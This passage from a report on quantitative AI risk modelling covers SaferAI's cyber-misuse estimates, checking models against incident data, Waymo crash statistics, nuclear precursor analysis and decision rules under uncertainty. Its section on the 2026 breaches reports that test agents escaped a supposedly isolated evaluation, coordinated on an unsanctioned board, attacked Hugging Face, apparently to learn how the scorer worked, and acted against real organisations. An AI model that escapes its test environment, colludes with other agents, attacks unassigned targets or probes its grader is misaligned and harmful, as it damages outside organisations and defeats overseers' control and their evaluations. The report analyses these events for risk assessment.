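The rest of the fall comes from the shape of the intervals. The simulated experts were shown the baseline ranges but often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetric one. For example, the baseline number of ransomware groups has a most likely value of 10 and a mean of about 18. A simulated expert who thinks AI will change nothing might keep the 10 and give a range of 6 to 14. The mean then drops to 10, so the model shows a 45% fall that the expert didn't predict.

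*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* identifies both causes. The same effect lowered individual factors in three other models. Increases elsewhere in those models outweighed it, but they probably still understate the uplift. SaferAI could avoid the problem by asking simulated experts how much AI would multiply each factor and applying the answer to the whole baseline distribution. The distribution would then stay the same if an expert expected no change.

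### How far the results can be trusted

The link between test scores and harm is the weakest. There is no data on how much more damage attackers do when their AI solves a harder Cybench task, so the link depends entirely on judgement. In eight of the nine risk models, that judgement came from one language model. SaferAI would prefer controlled trials, but points out that nobody could run a realistic one with state spies, and that trials can't measure AI systems that don't exist yet.

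Several simplifications push the estimates in different directions. In the models, every attacker has full use of the AI, which overstates the risk if safeguards block some of them. The models also leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI before defenders do. That is harder to justify over longer periods, since companies that lose money to attacks usually spend more on protection.

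Other omissions could make the estimates too low. SaferAI asked for average values with ranges and didn't model extreme losses separately, though it acknowledges that rare disasters may make up much of the expected damage. A completely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, so no multiple of the baseline can represent it. The nine narrow scenarios also can't be added up to give the total risk from cyber attacks, which is the number a developer would most want before a release.

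SaferAI's main defence of explicit numbers is that they let people see exactly where they disagree. A critic who rejects the figure of 700 ransomware groups or the 10% success rate can substitute another and recalculate the result. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be proved wrong more easily than words. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly statistics don't change, analysts know they should review the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could be defended almost whatever the statistics showed.

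This is a good argument for publishing the models, but not for acting on their results. SaferAI agrees, and recommends using them only for comparisons and general directions, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. Even using them to rank scenarios seems optimistic, because the problem with narrow intervals affects some models much more than others.

### Would it be better to ask about the total?

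Critics of the approach argued in 2026 that experts might do better if they read a full description of a new AI model and estimated how much damage it would do in a year. Their estimates could allow for effects that SaferAI's structure leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and the easiest victims eventually running out. The critics say that if experts agree about each step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a risk model with one fixed structure hides that disagreement.

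SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Two people asked about the total may imagine quite different attacks, so their answers could differ even if they agree about the facts. A single total also wouldn't show which part of an attack AI helps with most. The researchers conceded that they didn't know whether these advantages outweighed the errors from combining the separate estimates, and said they would like to test the two methods against each other.

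Trying both would have taken little work compared with the original study, since the same nine experts could each have answered one extra question. If their direct estimates had differed tenfold from the model's, the gap would have shown that something important was missing from the model or from the experts' thinking, but not which of the two was wrong.

### Applying the models to newer AI

SaferAI set its "current" level in October 2025, using results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the OpenAI agent, whose BountyBench score was already out of date. Later models have performed much better than both. Mythos Preview, for example, had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network by April 2026. The seven increases therefore apply to AI that attackers could use in late 2025, and probably understate what attackers can do with the best models of 2026.

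In principle, an analyst can update the result by entering new benchmark scores, without questioning the experts again. This works only while models still score differently on the benchmarks. A model that solves all the selected tasks gets SaferAI's highest estimate, and so does a far more capable successor. SaferAI has said it is working on adding incident reports and harder evaluations, such as simulated company networks. Experts would have to estimate the effect of each new indicator, and a human study of even one scenario takes weeks or months.

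## Can observed incidents confirm or refute a risk model?

Analysts can check a risk model's inputs, structure, intermediate predictions and final output. The final output gets the most attention, but it is the hardest to check for AI. One example of a risk model is SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which has a baseline of ten groups and about 128 successful attacks a year.

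| What to check | Example | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do about 30% of victims pay? | Partly, from the records of insurers and police |
| Structure | Do attackers get in by routes that the model leaves out? | Partly, from detailed reconstructions of real attacks |
| Intermediate predictions | Do groups of this kind succeed about 128 times a year? | Roughly, because many victims keep quiet |
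| Final output | Does AI raise yearly losses by as much as the model predicts? | Not yet |

The risk model's final output is an average over many possible years, but each real year gives only one observation. To test the effect of AI, analysts would also need to know what losses would have been without it, which nobody can observe directly.

A model's final output can also be correct because errors in its inputs cancel out. Twenty groups with half the success rate would produce the same 128 successes as the original ten. But if police arrested five groups, attacks would fall by half with ten groups and by a quarter with twenty. It is therefore worth checking the inputs separately even when the total looks right.

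### Ten incidents when the model predicted four

Suppose a model predicts four incidents a year and ten occur. Whether this shows the model is wrong depends on how precise its prediction was.

If the model puts the rate at exactly four incidents a year and incidents occur independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of ten or more in a year is 0.8%, so most analysts would reject the model if they observed that many.

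Now suppose the model's makers admit that they are unsure of the rate. They describe it with a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, with a mean of 4 and a shape of 2. (A lower shape means more uncertainty.) This gives a 90% interval for the rate of about 0.7 to 9.5. The chance of ten or more incidents is now

(2/3)¹⁰ × (1 + 10/3) = 7.5%,

which is too high to reject the model by the usual 5% standard. Instead, the analysts can update it. For a gamma distribution with shape a and mean m, let b = a/m. After n incidents in t years, the updated mean is (a + n)/(b + t), which here is (2 + 10)/(0.5 + 1), or 8 incidents a year.

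The vague model is hard to refute with either a very low or a very high incident count. It gives an 11% chance to a year with no incidents and a 5.4% chance to a year with eleven or more. The model with an exact rate gives a 1.8% chance to no incidents and a 2.1% chance to nine or more, so either result would count against that model.

Vagueness can count against a model when analysts compare the two. Exactly four incidents are 1.8 times as likely under the exact model as under the vague one, while exactly ten are four times as likely under the vague one. A forecaster who widens every range to avoid being wrong will therefore do worse in such comparisons than one whose precise forecasts are right.

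All this assumes that the analysts know about every incident. If only half of incidents reach the database, the ten they counted represent about twenty, and the updated mean becomes (2 + 10)/(0.5 + 0.5), or 12 a year. The vague model also fails the test it passed before, because the chance of ten or more *recorded* incidents drops from 7.5% to 0.6%.

Under-reporting can also reconcile a model with a low incident count. Suppose a rival model predicts an average of 20 incidents a year. If every incident were recorded, there would be a 1.1% chance of seeing ten or fewer, so a count of ten would suggest that the model greatly overestimates the risk. If only half are recorded, the same model predicts an average of ten recorded incidents.

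More years of data wouldn't fix this, because a rate of 20 with half of incidents recorded produces the same counts as a rate of 10 with all of them recorded. The analysts need separate evidence on the share that goes unrecorded.

A second database is one source of such evidence. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 20 appear in both. If the two are independent samples of all incidents, the first lists about 40% of them (20 of the second's 50), so the total is about 60/0.4, or 150. Two databases that both rely on news reports aren't independent, so they will overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimated total will be too low.

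### What incident databases leave out

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, and the database groups news stories about the same event into one incident. It includes alleged harms as well as proven ones. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but less useful for learning how often they happen.

The most important information missing from incident databases is exposure, meaning how much each system is used. If recorded chatbot incidents double while chatbot use triples, the incident rate falls by a third, but the database shows only the doubling. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to account for exposure in self-driving cars by dividing AIID incidents by 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over time, the raw count rose slightly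 and the rate fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant.

That rate isn't comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers, although the two look close. A denominator is helpful only if it covers the same activity as the count, and here the incidents come from several places and include near misses and software faults, while the miles come only from California.

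Recording also takes time, so the incident count for the latest year is always too low at first. An incident forecast built on the AIID corrects for this by scaling up the partial year according to the usual monthly pattern. For example, if editors have normally recorded 60% of a year's incidents by the end of September, 180 incidents by that date imply 300 for the year. But if the editors have become faster and now record 75% by then, the correct total is 240, and the correction creates a false increase.

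The forecast uses Poisson regression, which lets the expected count grow by a constant factor each year, and allows for a change of pace around 2021. It predicts that the yearly count of recorded incidents will be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030 (90% interval). The forecasters tuned this interval on only three past years, 2022 to 2024, and their model did not beat a simple recent average in every one of those years. They also note that one person compiled half of the reports. The count could rise or fall with how much time a few editors have, so a successful forecast of recorded incidents would be little evidence about harm.

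Journalists choose what to cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get into the database, while a small firm that loses money to an AI-written email may never learn that AI was involved. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, points out that voluntary reporting tends to miss events even in official systems that protect people who come forward. The AIID offers no formal legal protection. The paper recommends compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because a broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases.

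Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate the count. If the ten incidents in the example turn out to be six events that different outlets described differently, the count no longer casts serious doubt on the exact model, which gives a 21% chance of six or more events.

### When is an incident serious?

A model of serious harm has to be compared with a count of serious incidents, and people may disagree about which incidents are serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measures this disagreement. The tracker uses a language model to classify AIID incidents. So that its staff could compare language models with people, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm.

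The staff measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is how often one reviewer chose level i and the other chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. Squaring the gap makes a disagreement of two levels count four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act.

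Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but 0.31 is low enough to matter. A reviewer who called six incidents serious and one who called all ten serious would reach opposite conclusions about the model that predicted exactly four.

Language models make it easier to apply one standard to every report, but they don't remove the problem. Several matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, but the staff compared each language model with the consensus that the two reviewers reached after discussion, which is probably easier to match than one person's first impression. For the EU risk level, four of the eight language models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the staff rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classifications. However, they tested the new instructions on the same ten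 incidents they had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

Rules about which incidents companies must report can hide harm before anyone has the chance to rate it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of eight criteria for passing an incident up to international bodies and tried it on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. From the difficult cases, they identified four ways in which existing rules miss incidents:

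- *Waiting for harm.* Under California's SB 53, stolen model weights (the files that make up a model) count as a critical incident only once someone suffers injury or loses property. The developer may see the theft but never the harm.
- *Judging each incident alone.* Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent at the peak. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, while millions of them are severe.
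- *Setting thresholds that nobody can test.* The EU AI Act refers to infringements of fundamental rights, which a developer can't read off its data. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage are clear but exclude a lot of real harm.
- *Looking for events when the harm is continuous.* OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start date and no single incident to report.

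For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level and reporting unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. This would also help in checking risk models, because it gives a rate with a denominator. Companies would first have to agree on definitions, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

Ten hand-picked cases can show that gaps exist, but not what share of incidents is missed because of them. The framework also leaves much to judgement. It requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5 to escalate cases like the Grok images. Gomez and colleagues say this case did not reach 4 in any single category under the scale's written definitions, but they escalated it after considering the images together. This seems the right decision, but another assessor could follow the same rules and decide otherwise.

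### Waymo's crashes

Self-driving taxis are the best example of an AI system with known exposure. American regulators require operators to report crashes, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals are exact Poisson for Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known.

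| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Exposure also matters when interpreting these figures. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles, even though the total rose from about 156 to 183, because its mileage grew faster. In a database that only counts incidents, safety would seem to have worsened.

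Chance is a minor source of doubt here, since the reduction is very large even at the low end of the widest interval. The human crash rate is a larger source. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to correct for this. The reduction in injury crashes is 82% with that correction, but it would be 74% without it and 87% if 50% of crashes went unreported. The intervals don't include this uncertainty, because the 32% comes from several sources and Waymo has no simple way to calculate how uncertain it is.

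The human rate also explains most of the difference in Waymo's estimated injury reduction between cities. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore largely due to the high human rate there. Waymo weights the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most, which is sensible but adds another assumption.

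An independent study gives a smaller but still large reduction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Comparison was difficult mainly because self-driving companies must report tiny bumps that people never mention to the police. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

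The rate is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places, but the precision depends almost entirely on the smaller group, as Waymo explains on its site. The interval would barely change even if people had driven a thousand times as far. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* is therefore mistaken in objecting that the samples are too unequal to compare.

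A better objection is that the comparison doesn't account for differences in driving conditions and drivers. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slow crashes do less damage. The human crash rates Waymo uses aren't adjusted for the time of day either, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour. Critics also point out that the average driver includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but a sober passenger deciding whether to take one needs a comparison with sober drivers.

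Insurance claims offer a partial check because they come from different records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It had 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

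Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because those companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't measure how often crashes happen. The mix can easily mislead. Rear-end crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers, and their share is higher only because its other injury crashes fell much further.

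Waymo's data are strong evidence about injuries on the streets where it operates, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few to tell whether Waymo halved the death rate or left it unchanged. The data also don't cover motorways or other kinds of AI. To publish an equivalent rate, a chatbot company would need to know how many people used its product and what happened to them afterwards.

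### A forecast that comes due in 2027

Some predictions about AI harm will soon meet official statistics. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans report to the FBI. The figure was $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. These are the experts' median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress:

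| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The FBI usually publishes its annual total the following spring, so the 2026 figure should be available in 2027. It can be used to test whether the panel can forecast reported losses, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI causes them.

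One reason is that losses were already growing by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that growth continued, the total for 2026 would be about $27 billion, which is between the two forecasts. Someone could have predicted that total without considering AI.

The total also depends on how many victims report the crime. If the share who report rose from 20% to 25% and crime stayed the same, reported losses would rise from $21 billion to about $26 billion, slightly more than the slow forecast. Cryptocurrency prices, new kinds of fraud that don't need AI, and better bank protections could all shift the total by similar amounts.

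The result also would not show which scenario is coming true. The scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, so the 2026 forecasts differ only because the panel expects early signs of whichever scenario is under way. If forecasts under either scenario typically miss by about 20%, a result of exactly $31 billion would be only about 1.8 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress.

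To isolate AI's effect, analysts would need to compare cases that differ in AI's role and little else. They could check whether crimes in which AI should help a lot, such as impersonating a relative's voice, grow faster than crimes in which it helps less. Many of LEAP's forecasters named deception as the main way AI would increase losses, so this comparison would test their reasoning as well as their forecast totals. It would still be imperfect, because criminals may abandon other frauds for those that AI has made easier.

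### Nuclear power and the accidents that almost happened

Nuclear engineers had to check risk models with almost no accidents to count. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year by combining failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves with diagrams of how those failures could lead to an accident.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group thought the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the data were thin, the statistics were weak, and human behaviour and failures with a common cause were hard to allow for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

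Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. At ten times that rate, it would have been about 18%. The accident counted against the estimate, but one event wasn't enough to tell how far off it was.

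The accident at Three Mile Island supported the structure of the 1975 study's model, although the study probably gave this kind of accident too low a probability. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The study had concluded that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated.

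There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was at low power, the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear account of the incident.

An event like this is a precursor, because it completes part of a path to serious harm without causing that harm. The Lewis group had recommended studying precursors, and in 1979 the regulator started a programme that still does so. For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a risk model to calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand. A simple estimate of the accident rate is then

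rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T,

where pᵢ is that chance for precursor i and T is the number of reactor-years.

Suppose 1,000 reactor-years pass without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is too high to test a claim of 1 in 20,000. But if those years also included 35 precursors, we can estimate the rate from each one's chance of becoming an accident: 1 in 20 for one of them, 1 in 200 for four and 1 in 10,000 for thirty. These chances add up to 0.073 expected accidents, so the estimated rate is about 1 in 14,000 per reactor-year.

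Over two-thirds of that total comes from one event. If that event's chance of becoming an accident was 1 in 5, the estimated rate would be about 1 in 4,500. Each event's chance of becoming an accident also comes from a risk model, so analysts can use precursors to check how often the early failures happen, but not whether the model is right about the remaining barriers. The programme's first report, in 1982, estimated a rate of severe core damage tens of times higher than the 1975 figure, and the nuclear industry disputed how the programme's analysts had judged those barriers.

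### What can the breaches of 2026 update?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents in tests by AISI and Anthropic also acted against real organisations that summer.

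These events are precursors in the sense used in nuclear safety. An agent attacked a target nobody had assigned to it, got outside the test and reached a real system, which are three steps on a path that could end in serious damage. But nobody has a credible figure for the last step, the chance that such a breach causes a disaster. If an analyst counts five breaches in a year, the expected number of disasters that year is 0.005 if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and 0.25 if each had a 1 in 20 chance. Nuclear analysts can calculate the equivalent chance for a plant from its remaining pumps and valves, but there is no agreed list of the barriers that remained between the Hugging Face agents and a disaster.

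How to count the Hugging Face attack is also unclear. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined, but they were in contact with each other, so the Wilson interval of 56% to 61%, which assumes they acted independently, is too narrow. If the correlation between agents were 0.5, the formula for repeated attempts from the section on metrics would make 1,200 agents equivalent to about two independent ones. For estimating a rate, the attack is therefore closer to one incident than to 700.

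The attack is more informative about a risk model's structure. If each agent had a small, independent chance of misbehaving, 700 attackers in one exercise would be practically impossible. Analysts should therefore not assume independence for agents that can find a way to communicate, even though one attack can't establish how often agents will cooperate. They should also drop the assumption that a test environment keeps agents in.

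The test runs also provide a check on an intermediate prediction. If AISI's rate of 8.2% for agents with internet access also applied to Anthropic's, three breaches in 141,006 runs would mean that about 37 of those runs, or roughly 1 in 3,800, had access by mistake. Anthropic could compare this number with its logs. If thousands of runs had access, Anthropic's agents were much less likely to attack than AISI's, perhaps because the models and tasks were different. They were more likely to attack if only a few runs had access.

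No published model appears to have predicted the rate of such breaches. SaferAI's nine scenarios all begin with a human attacker, so they don't cover an agent that attacks unprompted. The June 2026 preprint on loss of control gives a probability for 2070 but no yearly number of smaller failures, and LEAP's question about a major harm event starts at 50 deaths or $100 billion. So the breaches can't directly confirm or refute those estimates. Someone surprised by the breaches should probably raise their estimate of later harm, but how much depends on their view of the last step.

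A testable prediction would specify the exposure in advance, for example by forecasting the number of attacks per 10,000 runs in which an agent can reach the internet. It would also need to separate attempts from successes. AISI has tightened access and added monitoring since July, so it may record fewer breaches next year even if agents try just as often. A model that predicts only breaches could then look too pessimistic even though the agents behave no better.

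## How can one decide when the interval is wide?

Incident records can't yet narrow most estimates of AI risk, so people often have to decide while the interval still includes both values that favour acting and values that favour doing nothing. Several rules exist for such cases, and they can lead even people who agree on the whole distribution to different decisions.

### Four rules for one safeguard

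The firm that modelled its losses from AI-aided attacks found that, with independent risk factors, its expected yearly loss had a mean of $12.6 million and a 90% interval from $0.53 million to $47 million. A $20 million safeguard would remove the loss. The table shows the recommendation under each of four rules, first with independent factors and then with factors that always rise and fall together.

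| Rule | Independent factors | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Buy if the mean loss exceeds the price | $12.6 million: decline | $73 million: buy |
| Buy if the 95th percentile exceeds the price | $47 million: buy | $225 million: buy |
| Buy if the chance of a loss above the price exceeds a tolerance | 15%: depends on the tolerance | 27%: depends on the tolerance |
| Choose the option with the smaller maximum regret over the 90% interval | Buy | Buy |

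The expected-loss rule weights every dollar of loss equally, which suits a firm that can absorb a bad year. Suppose instead that an average loss above $100 million a year would bankrupt the firm. The chance of such a loss is about 1.4%, and the owners should buy the safeguard if they count bankruptcy as a further loss of more than about $535 million. The rule can therefore account for bankruptcy, provided someone estimates how bad it would be.

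The percentile rule avoids that question, but it would also have the firm pay $46 million to remove an expected loss of $12.6 million. It is the same as an exceedance rule with a 5% tolerance, because the 95th percentile is above $20 million exactly when the chance of losing more than $20 million is above 5%. If the factors are independent, a firm with a 10% tolerance would buy the safeguard and one with a 20% tolerance would decline. Both rules depend only on whether the loss exceeds $20 million, so a loss of $21 million counts the same as a loss of $2 billion.

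Regret is the difference between what a decision costs and what the best decision would have cost. If the firm buys and the loss would have been $0.53 million, its regret is $19.5 million. If it declines and the loss is $47 million, its regret is $27 million. Under minimax regret, the firm chooses the option whose largest regret is smaller, so it buys. The rule assumes that a firm should guard against its worst avoidable mistake, however unlikely.

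Minimax regret still depends on probabilities, because the analyst uses them to choose the range. Over the 80% interval ($0.9 million to $29 million), declining has the lower maximum regret, $8.6 million, so the firm declines. The recommendation changes at an interval of about 87%, and nothing in the rule favours 90% over 80%. The rule also favours hedging. If the firm could protect 58% of its systems for 58% of the price, its maximum regret over the 90% interval would fall to about $11 million, but its expected cost would be about $17 million, $4 million more than if it bought nothing.

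### Looking for an option that survives a wrong model

The firm may doubt the distribution itself, especially the assumption of independence. Robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning, tests each option in many plausible futures and against several measures of success. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it among methods for choosing under deep uncertainty, but notes that its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

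Suppose the firm can also pay $5 million for monitoring that cuts the loss by 60%. The table gives the expected cost of each option, including any remaining loss, under four assumptions about dependence.

| Correlation between factors | Do nothing | Monitoring | Full safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate and loss per success at −0.5 | $9.1 million | $8.6 million | $20 million |
| None | $12.6 million | $10 million | $20 million |
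| Every pair at 0.5 | $30 million | $17 million | $20 million |
| Complete | $73 million | $34 million | $20 million |

Monitoring is the cheapest option in three of the four rows. When the firm had only two options, the decision changed at a correlation of about 0.26, which the firm couldn't distinguish from zero. With monitoring available, the full safeguard is cheapest only above about 0.62. The firm might have good reasons to think the true correlation is lower than that, so adding an option has made the decision less sensitive to the unknown correlation.

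Under this approach, the firm chooses an option with acceptable results in every plausible case over one with the best average result. If the firm can't afford an expected cost of more than $25 million, monitoring fails in the last row and only the full safeguard passes in every row. Someone still has to choose the rows and the limit, and a planner can make almost any cheap option fail by adding a bad enough case.

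### When the interval calls for more testing

Another approach is to set two thresholds for deciding whether a business should rely on an AI system, as *EnterpriseVal* proposes (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026). The business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on both before they see the results. The firm rejects a system that fails the outer threshold and can use one widely if it passes the stricter inner threshold. If a system falls between the two, the firm may use it with extra review or for fewer tasks. To decide, the firm uses the less favourable end of the interval for each measurement.

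Suppose the outer threshold is a harmful-answer rate of 1% and the inner one is 0.5%. If 5 of 1,000 test answers are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 1.2% and contains both thresholds. Ali and colleagues say testers should then collect more samples instead of giving a verdict. If the testers find 50 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.4% and 0.7%, and the firm can use the system with extra controls.

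The interval mattered in a pilot at a bank, where one model scored 80% on a check of drafts against credit policy and the inner threshold required more than 80%. The bank hadn't recorded sample sizes, so Ali and colleagues concluded that the difference between meeting and missing the threshold was meaningless without more graded items.

The rule assumes that waiting does less harm than a wrong verdict. For the firm with the safeguard, learning the exact value of every factor would be worth at most $4.9 million, so a $6 million study would be a waste even though the interval contains the $20 million price. When no study can narrow the interval in time, the rule needs a default. Ali and colleagues' algorithm rejects a system whose interval contains both thresholds and flags the need for more samples. Rejection is a reasonable default for a drafting tool, but less so for a safety measure, because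 rejecting one leaves people exposed to the risk.

British nuclear regulation also has a middle zone, but it requires protection there instead of more data. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, safety engineers commonly apply the ALARP principle, which requires an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator can often add a barrier without knowing exactly where in the zone its plant's risk lies.

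### Belief and Plausibility

All these rules need a probability, a distribution or at least a range of plausible values. Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts on AI catastrophe should report more than these. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of an AI-caused apocalypse.

His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome. One side in six is known to have a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

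Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The last column of the table uses another common conversion, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

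| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |

Two experts who both say "25%" could therefore mean very different things. One thinks she knows the process well and that it leads to catastrophe a quarter of the time. The other knows almost nothing about it, and the little evidence he has points three to one against catastrophe. Research could change his estimate a lot and hers hardly at all.

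Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics and concerned participants, whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. The skeptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

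A Bayesian would reply that a choice still depends on how one splits the unassigned probability between the outcomes. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if the die shows a star. Belief supports paying up to $1 for it and Plausibility up to $4, so at a price of $2 they don't settle whether to buy. In the release example, delay was better if the chance of serious uplift was above 6.7%. A developer with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 99.7%. If it releases the model, it is acting as if less than about 6.6% of the unassigned 0.996 belongs to serious uplift, whether or not it states that share.

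Bayesians can also describe the difference between the two experts, using a distribution over the unknown frequency. Hers would be concentrated at 25%, and his would be spread between 0% and 100%. Lohn accepts that distributions improve on single numbers, but objects that the evidence rarely justifies the shape they impose. His own formula has a similar problem, because it gives a probability of 100% when an expert has very slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999].

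### Combining experts who disagree

The method becomes less reliable when analysts combine estimates from several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining these estimates, the analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe.

If the experts' remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.8 are evidence against catastrophe, their combined weight is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and scales up the rest, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

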